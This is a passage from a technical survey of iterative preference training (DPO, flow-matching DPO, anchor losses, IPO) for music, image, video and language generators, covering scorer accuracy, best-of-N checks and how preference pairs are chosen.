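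Scorers also become less accurate as generators change. On 799 Music Arena votes from February and March 2026, after new systems had joined, TuneJury agreed with listeners only 53.7% of the time. The accuracy of another music reward model, CMI-RM, fell from 73.4% to 56.1%. One cause was that TuneJury consistently scored some systems too high or too low, an error that would cancel in the loop, where the samples being compared come from the same generator. Correcting for it recovered only about five percentage points. Accuracy on April votes was 64%, so the size of the drop depends heavily on which generators are in the test.

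A scorer may also fail to measure whole aspects of quality. TuneJury's predictions depend little on the prompt. Removing the prompt changed the predicted winner in only 169 of 2,035 test pairs, and including it made the prediction correct in 89 of those and wrong in 80. A loop that used TuneJury alone would therefore do little to make clips match their descriptions. The competition entry combined TuneJury's and CLAP's scores with equal weight when choosing clips for fine-tuning. It also scored only the instrumental part of each training track, because TuneJury's score for the full mix partly depended on whether there were vocals.

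TuneJury can also misjudge simple artificial sounds. It gave a pure tone at 1,760 Hz a score of −0.07, higher than the average of −0.18 for 20 clips of real music, although it scored white noise far lower, at about −4. Scores also depend on clip length. Cutting eight music clips from ten seconds to one lowered their average from −0.10 to −0.75, so scores are comparable only between clips of equal length.

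### Explicit and implicit rewards

A generator trained with DPO comes with a scorer at no extra cost. Its implicit reward and the score of an ordinary, explicit reward model are

$$r_{\text{implicit}}=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad r_{\text{explicit}}=u\cdot z(x,y)$$

Here $z(x,y)$ is the internal vector that a language model computes from the prompt and response, and $u$ is a learned list of weights. Both kinds can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss.

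In 2024 Chen and colleagues used the implicit reward to run the loop without an external scorer. They started from two language models already trained with DPO and sampled 16 responses per prompt. Under the raw reward, winning responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than losing ones, so they subtracted a penalty for each character. They also mixed in some of the original preference data. After two rounds, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for one model and from 18.2% to 27.6% for the other. Scoring responses with the models' own marks out of five instead gave only 14.1% and 21.8%. The gains from the implicit reward did not continue beyond three rounds, and Chen and colleagues note that Self-Rewarding Language Models has the same limit.

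An explicit reward model generally works better than an implicit one. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds on three language models. On data like the training set, they were about equally accurate. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit one was 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 at worst. In iterative training with a 2-billion-parameter generator, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% after offline DPO to 13.9% after two rounds with an explicit reward, and to 11.1% after two rounds with an implicit one.

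*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. The implicit reward is a sum over the tokens in a response, and raising the probability of one token takes probability away from its alternatives. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word, it can make "Certainly" less likely, although the meaning is the same. An explicit model scores an internal vector representing the response, and these vectors tend to be similar for responses with similar meanings.

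To test this, they trained both kinds of model to prefer responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree, then had the models rank paraphrases of those responses. The explicit models ranked every pair correctly. The implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so training had reversed their ranking of the new wordings.

Razin and colleagues tested another explanation, that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the model must be able to generate good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise routes that visit every point in a network exactly once and return to the start. The implicit models identified 99.3% of the correct routes in new pairs but could not generate any, which counts against this explanation.

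Explicit models do not do better on every kind of new data. When Razin and colleagues trained reward models on general chat and tested them on mathematics and code, implicit models did as well or better. The samples in a loop are usually closer to the paraphrase case, with familiar kinds of prompts and new wording, so explicit models should do better there.

The main opposing evidence comes from Chen and colleagues. On 500 pairs of their generator's responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an explicit model trained on the same data. But the pairs came from a dataset built from the responses that the implicit reward scored highest and lowest. This gave it an advantage, because it was unusually confident on those pairs.

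Zhang and colleagues ran a more balanced test, in which both kinds of model picked the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses to each prompt. The explicit model was more accurate for every number of responses. The gold reward was also an explicit model, which may have favoured the explicit model being tested, but the result is consistent with Lin's and Razin's. Another drawback of the implicit reward is that it can only be estimated for diffusion and flow-matching generators.

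### Best-of-N as a test before training

Best-of-N, which Hung and colleagues used to support their choice of CLAP, is a low-compute way to check any scorer before using it for training. If the highest-scoring of N samples is no better than a random one by a different measure, training on the same scores is unlikely to help.

The other standard should be as independent of the scorer as possible. Kim and colleagues ran best-of-N with TuneJury on four music generators, using 100 prompts and up to 32 clips per prompt, for a total of 12,800 clips, compared with 100,000 for a single round of TangoFlux. The TuneJury score rose with N, as it must when the clip with the highest score is selected. The CLAP score rose too, but TuneJury takes CLAP vectors as input, so the two may share errors, a problem that also limited TangoFlux's best-of-N test. Distances from real music gave conflicting results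 depending on the audio model used to compute them. Human listeners would provide a clearer answer.

Playing listeners the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring clips for each prompt would be even more informative for this loop, because training will use those pairs. With two hundred such pairs, the estimate of label accuracy would have a standard error of about three percentage points.

Best-of-N tests the scorer only on outputs that the current generator produces fairly often. Its KL divergence from ordinary sampling is at most $\log N-(N-1)/N$, or about 2.5 for N = 32. The Anthropic training run that Dong and colleagues cite reached a KL divergence of more than 25. Best-of-N would need about 200 billion samples per prompt to match that. A scorer can therefore pass the test at N = 32 and still fail on the outputs that appear later in training.

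## Sampling and choosing the preference pairs

Building preference pairs requires choosing which prompts to use, how many outputs to generate for each, and which two outputs to pair. TangoFlux selects prompts at random, generates five clips for each, and pairs the highest-scoring clip with the lowest-scoring one. Other recipes differ at each of these steps.

### Prompts

Most recipes draw prompts at random, sometimes with a separate batch for each round. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) splits the 63,967 prompts of UltraFeedback, a public set of chatbot instructions, into three batches, one for each round. Random sampling uses some computation on prompts the generator already handles well.

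Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, look for prompts on which the generator favours the wrong answer. They measure this by

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

which is high when the generator finds the loser more probable than the winner. Computing it requires a finished pair, so their method, DOTA, first groups similar prompts into clusters and tries a few from each. It then draws more prompts from clusters with high averages, but sometimes returns to neglected ones.

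With Llama-3-8B, three rounds on 30% of the prompts gave an average score of 42.8 on nine benchmarks. Using every prompt gave 42.4 and took over three times as much computation, while a random 30% gave 39.3. These results support DOTA better than its derivation does. The size of a weight update depends on the slope of the measure, whereas Zhang and colleagues argue that pairs with a high value produce large updates. The measure also favours pairs with long winning responses, because longer responses have lower probabilities.

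### The arithmetic of best against worst

Suppose that, for one prompt, the proxy scores and the true quality of the samples both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. If the winner leads by $g$ in score, it leads by $0.5g$ in true quality on average, with random variation of standard deviation $\sqrt{1.5}$. The chance that it really is better is therefore

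$$P(\text{correct label})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5\,g}{\sqrt{1.5}}\right)\approx\Phi(0.41\,g)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two random samples differ by 1.13 on average, and their label is correct two times in three. The best and worst of five differ by 2.33, and their label is correct about four times in five.

This calculation assumes that the scorer's errors are equally large at every score. Suppose instead that one clip in ten has an artefact, such as exaggerated bass, that always puts it at the top of the ranking. The true quality of these clips averages one standard deviation below that of ordinary clips. Five samples include at least one such clip 41% of the time, and one of them then wins. The table gives the winner's true quality relative to the average ordinary clip.

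| Samples per prompt | Score gap, best to worst | Correct labels | Winner's true quality | Winner's true quality with the artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 67% | +0.28 | +0.04 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 81% | +0.58 | −0.07 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 88% | +0.77 | −0.38 |
| 200 | 5.49 | 99% | +1.37 | −1.00 |

The second and third columns show results without the artefact. With the artefact, the winner of five is about as good as a clip picked at random, which averages −0.10, and the share of correct labels falls from 81% to 63%. Generating more clips makes the winner worse, because at least one clip is more likely to contain the artefact.

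The samples also need to differ in quality. For a language model, the usual control is the temperature $T$. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so a low temperature makes responses more alike. Diffusion and flow-matching samples differ because each starts from different noise. Their main control is guidance strength, which sets how much the sampler exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt at each step. Strong guidance makes outputs follow the prompt more closely but reduces their variety.

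If a change in sampling settings halved the spread in true quality while the scorer's errors stayed the same size, the share of correctly labelled pairs would fall from 81% to 68% when each pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scored of five samples. Too much randomness produces broken outputs. Published language-model recipes use temperatures between about 0.7 and 1.0, usually without testing alternatives.

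### Why the very worst sample can be a poor loser

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how far extra samples help by running one round of DPO on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a reward model to score the responses. Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 23.8% against GPT-4 Turbo. Training on best-worst pairs raised it to 31.9% with two samples per prompt, 45.2% with five and 46.9% with 20, but only to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

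To find the cause, they generated 200 responses per prompt and picked seven: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained each model separately on each of the 21 possible pairs, for 84 training runs in total. A smaller test with 400 responses gave the same pattern. These are its results when the winner was always the highest-scoring response.

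| Position of the loser's score | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| 1 standard deviation below | 48.3% |
| Mean | 48.2% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 42.3% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 28.4% |

Training gains little from a rejected response that scores too close to the chosen one, or from the lowest-scoring response. Rejected responses that score between the mean and two standard deviations below it work about equally well. In a normal distribution, only about nine of 400 responses would score below that range, so a few outliers seem to explain why the lowest-scoring response works poorly.

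These pairs may teach the generator little because the worst of 400 responses is often broken in an obvious way. The generator can then separate the pair by avoiding a failure it rarely makes, without learning what distinguishes a good answer from an average one. This would also explain why these pairs gave the lowest training loss. Xiao and colleagues suggest instead that a huge score gap saturates the loss and leaves little to learn, but this seems less likely because the DPO loss uses only which response won, not the scores.

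Their practical rule is to choose the best of all the samples as the winner and the worst of five random samples as the loser. With this rule, results on most of the models kept improving as the number of samples increased to 200. The improvement is modest for the amount of extra sampling, though. They quote another group's win rate of 48.2% for the same model, obtained with the usual method of pairing the best and worst of five samples. Their own best result with this rule is only 0.9 points higher.

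The quality of the winner seems to matter more. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that if winners come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and losers from $\pi_l$, the generator that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the losers are ordinary samples from the reference model and $\beta=1$, the result is $\pi_w$, so the generator learns to imitate the winners. In their experiments, better winners consistently improved the model, while changing the losers had little effect. The formula assumes that winners and losers are drawn independently. The best of a batch always scores above the worst, so the formula is only a rough guide to best-worst pairs. It is consistent with the table, where a broad range of losers worked equally well.

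Tsai and colleagues found no trend in win rate when they trained Llama 3.1 8B with one, three, five or seven samples per prompt. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 43.9% and 46.0%. But they also added a GPT-4o response to every set, so even a single sample could be paired with a strong response. Without the GPT-4o responses, the win rate with five samples fell from 43.9% to 37.0%.

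### Which pairs to keep

Many recipes discard pairs with a small score gap. The song generator JAM, for example, uses a threshold of 0.15. In the model above, the label is correct 58% of the time when the gap is 0.5 and 79% of the time when it is 2. The filter also changes the mix of prompts, because it removes those whose samples are all about equally good.

Experiments show little benefit from requiring a large score gap between the two responses in a pair. Tsai and colleagues had GPT-4o rate responses from zero to six and varied the minimum gap from one to five. The number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815, but the win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%, peaking at a gap of three. Each setting had only one training run, so the differences could be noise. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) removes near-ties and then compares ways of choosing among the remaining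 pairs. The average benchmark score was 61.0 with the largest gaps, 60.8 with random ones and 60.0 with the smallest.

A threshold that works for one dataset may not suit another. *ξ-DPO* (2026) gives less weight to pairs that the generator already separates by more than a set threshold. Setting this threshold at the 99.9th percentile made a Llama model repeat itself on data with small gaps, while the 95th percentile was too low for a Mistral model on data with large gaps.

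Pairs can also be filtered by the generator's own margin, which is the difference in implicit reward between the two responses. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, tested this as a way to get the most from a limited number of human labels, using a reward model in place of the annotators. They sampled eight responses per prompt from a Llama-3-8B model already trained with DPO, computed the implicit reward of each, and compared three ways to choose which of the 28 possible pairs to label. Pairs with the smallest difference in implicit reward gave the best results, followed by random pairs, and pairs with the largest difference gave the worst.

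The generator's implied ranking agreed with the labels on about 55% of the small-margin pairs, compared with 61% to 63% of the large-margin ones, so it had more left to learn from the small-margin pairs. Over three rounds of 5,000 pairs, always choosing small-margin pairs kept improving the model, while choosing pairs at random improved it at first and then made it worse. Using more of the labels in early rounds was slightly better than using more in later ones, with win rates of 13.5% and 12.1% as judged by GPT-4.

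This is compatible with using large score gaps, because a pair can have a large gap in proxy score and a small one in implicit reward. Such a pair has a reliable label that the generator has yet to learn. Yang and colleagues used the same reward model to label the pairs and, alongside GPT-4, to judge the results, so their labels were correct by definition. With a noisy scorer, choosing hard pairs could lead to more wrong labels.

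Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, made pairs harder as training went on. They built each pair without a scorer by asking a Mistral-7B model for a winning response worth ten out of ten and a losing one worth a lower mark. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on the benchmark that Xiao and colleagues used.

| Mark requested for the loser | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
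|---|---|---|---|
| 3, then 5, then 7 | 23.4% | 24.2% | 25.9% |
| Always 3 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 23.7% |

The final difference of 2.2 points comes from a test of 805 prompts, and Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs. The result is suggestive, but it doesn't show that a loop with an external scorer should narrow its gaps in the same way.

Keeping some old pairs can also help. Tsai and colleagues added some pairs from earlier rounds to each new batch, up to 30% of those from the previous round. Without them, the length-adjusted win rate fell from 44.9% to 35.0%, but the unadjusted rate fell only from 45.1% to 41.6%, so much of the apparent benefit depends on the length adjustment.

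### Several rewards at once: MR-FlowDPO

Most outputs have several qualities that matter, and a single scorer may miss some of them. If several scores are added, a large lead on one can outweigh a deficit on another. A clip could win for its clean sound despite ignoring the prompt, and training would then reward both traits.

Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MR-FLOWDPO*, avoid this by requiring the winner to lead on every score. They trained two flow-matching music generators, one with 400 million parameters and the other, MelodyFlow, with 1 billion. They used three rewards:

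- **Text match:** the CLAP score, from a version of CLAP trained on music.
- **Production quality:** the Audiobox-Aesthetics prediction, from one to ten.
- **Semantic consistency:** a score from HuBERT, a model that learns patterns in audio without labels, which they retrained on music.

The third reward uses 1,024 clusters of HuBERT's internal vectors. At each moment of a clip, the similarity between the current vector and each cluster centre gives the probability of that cluster. The reward is the logarithm of the highest probability at each moment, averaged over the clip.

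A high value means every moment closely resembles a familiar musical pattern. Silence and noise can also score highly, so Ziv and colleagues set an upper limit on this score. For each of the three rewards, they also excluded the lowest-scoring 5% of clips.

The generator produced 16 clips for each of 20,000 random training prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt and 2.4 million in total. A pair qualified if its gap on one reward was larger than 95% of all gaps on that reward, and the clip that scored higher on that reward also led on the other two by more than their median gaps. For each reward, Ziv and colleagues selected 30,000 pairs in which that reward had the large gap, 90,000 in all.

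That is more than the rule would produce if the rewards were independent. About 120,000 pairs would pass the 95% test on each reward, and one in 16 of these would meet the other two conditions, leaving 7,500. Either the three scores tend to rise together, or the code follows the published pseudocode, which compares only the sizes of the gaps and does not check which clip scores higher.

The method also adds the winner's scores to the prompt during training, as in "Audio quality is 8.24". When generating music, it sets the scores in the prompt to the 99th percentile. The next table shows results for the smaller generator on 1,000 held-out tracks. Tempo variation is the standard deviation of the estimated beats per minute across short sections of a clip, so lower values mean a steadier rhythm.

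| Training | Production quality | CLAP score | Tempo variation | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.58 | 0.33 | 7.77 | 0.78 |
| Text match only | 7.80 | 0.38 | 8.40 | 1.04 |
| Text match and production quality | 8.33 | 0.35 | 8.06 | 1.99 |
| All three rewards | 8.26 | 0.37 | 6.00 | 1.76 |
| All three, without the conditions on the other two rewards | 7.99 | 0.37 | 6.84 | 0.76 |

Training on text match alone made the rhythm less steady, and only the third reward corrected this. Replacing that reward with Audiobox-Aesthetics' enjoyment score raised tempo variation to 8.19, which was worse than before training. Requiring the winner to lead on all three rewards improved production quality and rhythm but more than doubled the Fréchet distance from real music. Some of the improvement in rhythm also comes from putting scores in the prompt, since tempo variation was 7.30 without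 them.

Five annotators compared clips for each of 100 prompts and preferred the trained models overall. The results are net win rates, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. The smaller model beat its own starting point by 25 points overall, with a margin of error of 12, and also led on sound quality, text match and musicality. The larger model beat MelodyFlow by 17 points overall and 43 on sound quality, but by only 2 on text match, well within the margin of error.

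Ziv and colleagues also had people label 32,000 pairs, then applied their automatic rule to the same pool of clips to get another 32,000. Training on either set gave similar automatic scores. This comparison favours the automatic rule, because two of the scores are rewards that the rule used to choose pairs. Listeners did not compare the resulting models.

MR-FlowDPO ran for only one round and took all its pairs from the starting generator, so it is offline training by the definitions used here. Over several rounds, the thresholds would need recalculating each time, because the spread of every score changes with the generator.

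## The training step on preference pairs

Training on a round's pairs must make each winner more probable relative to its loser. For a language model, the DPO loss needs the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser under both the generator and the reference model. For diffusion and flow-matching models, as Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain in *FlowCPO*, computing each log-probability requires solving the equation that maps noise to data, which takes too much computation to repeat at every training step. Preference losses for these models use prediction errors instead.

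### From log-probabilities to prediction errors

Each step of a diffusion model draws a slightly cleaner version of the output from a Gaussian distribution whose centre depends on the network's prediction. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance from the centre. Comparing two networks' log-probabilities for one step therefore amounts to comparing their squared errors.

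Flow matching follows a fixed path from each draw of noise, so its steps have no probabilities to compare. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces these fixed paths with a random process that has the same distribution of samples at every noise level. The steps of this process are Gaussian, so the comparison again reduces to squared errors, this time in the predicted velocity.

Let $e_\theta(x)$ be the generator's squared velocity error on a sample $x$ mixed with noise $\epsilon$ at level $t$, and let $e_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the reference model's error on the same mixture. The flow-matching version of the DPO loss is

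$$e_\theta(x)=\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-(\epsilon-x)\big\|^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-FM}}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\,\big[\,e_\theta(x^w)-e_{\text{ref}}(x^w)-e_\theta(x^l)+e_{\text{ref}}(x^l)\,\big]\Big)$$

The first two terms in the brackets give the change in the winner's error relative to the reference model, and the last two subtract the corresponding change for the loser. The loss falls when the generator improves more on the winner than on the loser. Using errors in the predicted noise instead gives the Diffusion-DPO loss. Each update uses only one random noise level per pair, so the loss is a rough estimate. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same noise and noise level for all four terms, which should cancel some of the randomness.

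The loss needs only a ranking, so the reward model can score something made from the generator's output rather than the output itself. In *Golden Anchor for Video Generation* (2026), a text-to-image model trains on pairs of its own images. A frozen second model turns each image into a video, and a reward model ranks the videos.

When noise errors are converted to velocity errors, $\beta$ can either vary with $t$ or stay constant. On the straight path from data to noise, the squared noise error is $(1-t)^2$ times the squared velocity error. An exact conversion therefore replaces $\beta$ with $\beta(1-t)^2$, which is close to zero when the sample is almost pure noise. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared this with a constant $\beta$ on a text-to-video model. The first three columns below show how often VideoReward, the reward model that also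 labelled the training pairs, scored the trained model's video above the starting model's. VBench is a separate benchmark.

| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match to text | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83.2 |
| $\beta(1-t)^2$ | 88% | 91% | 28% | 80.9 |
| Constant $\beta$ | 91% | 81% | 68% | 83.4 |

With the exact conversion, the videos scored higher on visual quality under the reward model but followed their prompts much less well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the weak penalty at high noise levels. But a small $\beta$ also shrinks the gradient at those levels, where a generator determines much of a video's overall content, so the model may have learned mostly about appearance.

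Values of $\beta$ are far larger than in language models. Li and colleagues give 2,500 as a typical effective value, compared with about 0.1 for text. Much of the difference comes from multiplying by the number of generation steps, 1,000, because the loss estimates the whole path from a single step. Li and colleagues note that such a large multiplier forces developers to use tiny learning rates, around $10^{-8}$.

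### A falling loss with a worse fit

Suppose $\beta=2{,}000$ and training has raised the error on a pair's winner by 0.0002 and on its loser by 0.0010, both relative to the reference model. The bracket equals $0.0002-0.0010=-0.0008$, so the sigmoid's input is 1.6. The loss is $-\log\sigma(1.6)=0.184$, down from 0.693 at the start of training. The generator fits the winner worse than before, but the loss is the same as if training had lowered the winner's error by 0.0008 and left the loser's unchanged.

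During Diffusion-DPO training of the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, Fu and colleagues observed that the errors on winners and losers both rose while the gap between them widened. After long training, the images showed oversaturated colours and false textures.

Language models behave similarly. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both winner and loser towards zero. The effect can be milder, as *ACPO* (2026) found when it tracked implicit rewards in a model that handles images and text. The winner's reward rose at first, then declined to about +2, while the loser's fell to −25. The winner was still slightly more probable than under the reference model, but nearly all of the gap between the rewards came from suppressing the loser.

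Probabilities add up to one, so if training lowers the probability of both the winner and the loser, other responses must become more likely, and these may be worse than either. The risk is greater in mathematics, where few responses are correct. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), earlier studies found that DPO tends to harm mathematical and reasoning ability, and several attributed this to pairs whose two responses are very similar.

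A short calculation shows why similar pairs cause trouble. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the winner's and loser's errors with respect to the weights. A small step of size $\eta$ that lowers the first error and raises the second changes the winner's error by about

$$\Delta e_w\approx-\eta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

The first term is the benefit of fitting the winner, and the second is the side effect of fitting the loser worse. The side effect dominates when the two gradients point in similar directions, as they do for similar samples, and the loser's is longer. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors*, argue that the loser's gradient is usually longer because gradients grow with the error and a well-trained model already fits the winner closely.

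Their pairs use real videos as winners and the model's own reconstructions of those videos as losers. In the loop described here, both samples come from the same generator, so neither should start with a consistently larger error. But training raises the loser's error, which makes its gradient larger and the harmful case increasingly likely. This would explain why the model tends to get worse on winners late in training. In *ACPO*, the marked decline began after step 1,000.

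A response's probability can fall without the model getting worse. For new responses sampled from the reference model, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, which is negative once the generator has changed at all. Their log-probability therefore falls on average, even if the new model is better. Hung and colleagues cite earlier work that found performance improving while the likelihoods of winners fell. Prediction errors are less constrained than probabilities, because a network's error can rise on every sample at once.

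### Anchor terms

The simplest protection is to add a loss for fitting the winner. TangoFlux's CRPO loss adds the ordinary flow-matching error on the winning clip:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-FM}}+\mathbb{E}\,\big[e_\theta(x^w)\big]$$

How much this helps depends on $\beta$. Li and colleagues show that the preference loss performs ordinary fine-tuning on the winner and reversed fine-tuning on the loser, both with the same weight:

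$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-FM}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big[\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,(g_w-g_l)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the number inside the sigmoid of the loss. At the start $z=0$, so with $\beta=2{,}000$ the weight shared by the winner and loser is 1,000. The anchor adds 1 to the winner's weight, making it 1,001. In the worked example the shared weight has fallen to 336, and it reaches 1 only when $z$ is about 7.6. With $\beta$ this large, the anchor has little influence until training has separated most pairs.

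In the 2024 preprint of *TANGOFLUX*, Hung and colleagues compared training with and without the anchor over several rounds, using fixed pairs from the base model. With both losses, the errors on winners and losers rose in every round, as did the gap between the two errors. The rise accelerated after the third round without the anchor but stayed gradual with it. Training with the anchor also gave a higher CLAP score, with about the same Fréchet distance and label KL. These results are consistent with the anchor slowing the drift without preventing it.

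The evidence for better output is modest, because CLAP is also the proxy reward and, according to the preprint, these scores come from the AudioCaps training set. Hung and colleagues write that performance improved despite the rising errors, but in their other experiment with reused pairs, the CLAP score peaked in the second round and then fell. Testing on training captions might explain the difference. Because this experiment used fixed pairs, it also doesn't show how much the anchor helps in the normal loop, where each round brings new clips.

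Language models use the same idea. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) trains on pairs of worked solutions and adds the negative log-probability of the winner, divided by its length:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The reason, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that DPO teaches a model to tell good solutions from bad ones, but the model must also be able to write the good ones. The guide shows the term as a single setting in TRL, a library for training language models. Relative to DPO's weight, this anchor is stronger than TangoFlux's would be at $\beta=2{,}000$. With $\beta=0.1$, $\alpha=1$ and a 200-token winner, the anchor's weight on the winner's log-probability is 0.005, a tenth of DPO's initial 0.05.

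Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) adds the model's errors on both the winner and the loser to the DPO loss, with weights of 0.35 and 0.15 respectively and $\beta=0.05$. ERNIE-Image is a text-to-image model with 8 billion parameters. Baidu found that with plain DPO, the model could keep lowering the loss by making its errors on losers very large, which often led to collapse. Baidu calls this reward hacking, although the model is exploiting the loss and not the scorer.

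With these numbers, the preference loss puts a weight of at most $\beta$, or 0.05, on raising the loser's error, while the anchor puts 0.15 on lowering it. Unless the code scales the terms differently from the published formula, training always improves the fit to both images, with a weight of at least 0.10 on the loser and 0.35 on the winner. The method then amounts to fine-tuning on both images with more emphasis on the winner, which would prevent runaway errors.

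An anchor's usefulness depends on the quality of the samples it holds the generator to. Li and colleagues trained two image models on Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of human choices between images. The table shows average scores from HPSv3, a reward model for images.

| Training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.71 | 6.66 |
| Fine-tuning on winners only | 4.73 | 6.01 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 4.38 | 7.16 |
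| Linear-DPO | 5.25 | 7.16 |

Many of the dataset's images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and similar models. The winning images were good examples for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but imitating them made the stronger SDXL worse. In the loop, the winners come from the current generator, so anchoring to them does not pull it towards a weaker model. However, if the scorer gives higher scores to outputs with an artefact, the winners will contain that artefact and the anchor will reinforce it. The song generator JAM avoids this by anchoring to real songs.

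Other methods limit the harm from the loser. Fu and colleagues multiply the loser's gradient by

$$\lambda=(1-\mu)\,\frac{\|g_w\|^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}$$

capped at 1, where $\mu$ is a safety margin between 0 and 1. If the two gradients do not conflict, the loser keeps its full weight. Exact gradients would make each training step about 72% slower, so they use gradients with respect to the network's output, which cost almost nothing extra. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this raised the score from ImageReward, another reward model, from 0.17 with plain Diffusion-DPO to 0.62. Fine-tuning on winners alone scored 0.66. With $\mu=0.9$, the setting for this model, a loser whose gradient nearly matches the winner's keeps only a tenth of its weight, so the two methods are close relatives. On SDXL the safeguard made little difference, with scores of 1.02 before and 1.03 after, but both were well above the 0.85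 from winners alone.

Liu, Kong and colleagues instead add a penalty that applies only when the generator fits the winner worse than the reference model does. The penalty kept the generator's error on the winner at or below the reference model's. Without it, that error rose well above the reference model's late in training.

FlowCPO avoids subtracting errors. Han and colleagues define a mirror image of the generator, which moves away from a slowly updated copy of the generator in the opposite direction. The loss adds the generator's error on the winners to the mirror's error on the losers, so it cannot fall below zero, whereas a plain difference of errors can fall without limit. With pairs generated by the reference model, FlowCPO scored 0.87 on rendering text in images, against 0.74 for the flow-matching DPO loss. On pairs from other sources, fine-tuning on winners alone did better than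 FlowCPO on several reward scores.

### When the ranking is always certain

An anchor protects the winner but sets no limit on how far training separates a pair. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that DPO raises a response's probability as long as its true chance of winning exceeds the chance the generator implies. If 73% of people prefer the winner, the increase stops at $z=1$. A proxy reward always ranks the same pair the same way, so the increase never stops, even when the scorer has picked the wrong winner.

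The learning rate and the number of steps, along with $\beta$, then limit how far the generator moves. Under plain gradient descent on a single pair, $z$ grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a long run adds only about 0.7 to $z$. AdamW, the optimiser used for TangoFlux, rescales small gradients and can undo much of this slowdown. Li and colleagues worry instead that the weight shrinks too soon for an image model to refine fine details. Their linear weight falls more gradually and never drops below a small minimum, so the length of training matters even more.

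Developers stop training early. Baidu reports that a few DPO steps are enough when the base model and reward model are both strong. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that too much training badly damaged video quality even as some scores improved. They therefore used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while the original weights stay fixed. They also suggest adding supervised training on high-quality data to keep the model from drifting.

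Identity preference optimisation, or IPO, puts the stopping point into the loss. With $h_\theta$ again the log-ratio of generator to reference model, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The coefficient $\tau$ has the same role as $\beta$. At $\tau=0.1$ the target gap is 5, so the loss is lowest when the odds of the winner against the loser are about 148 times what they were under the reference model. A larger gap raises the loss again.

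The target follows from a different objective. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that IPO maximises the probability of beating a fixed opponent, minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best generator is then

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\text{ wins})/\tau}$$

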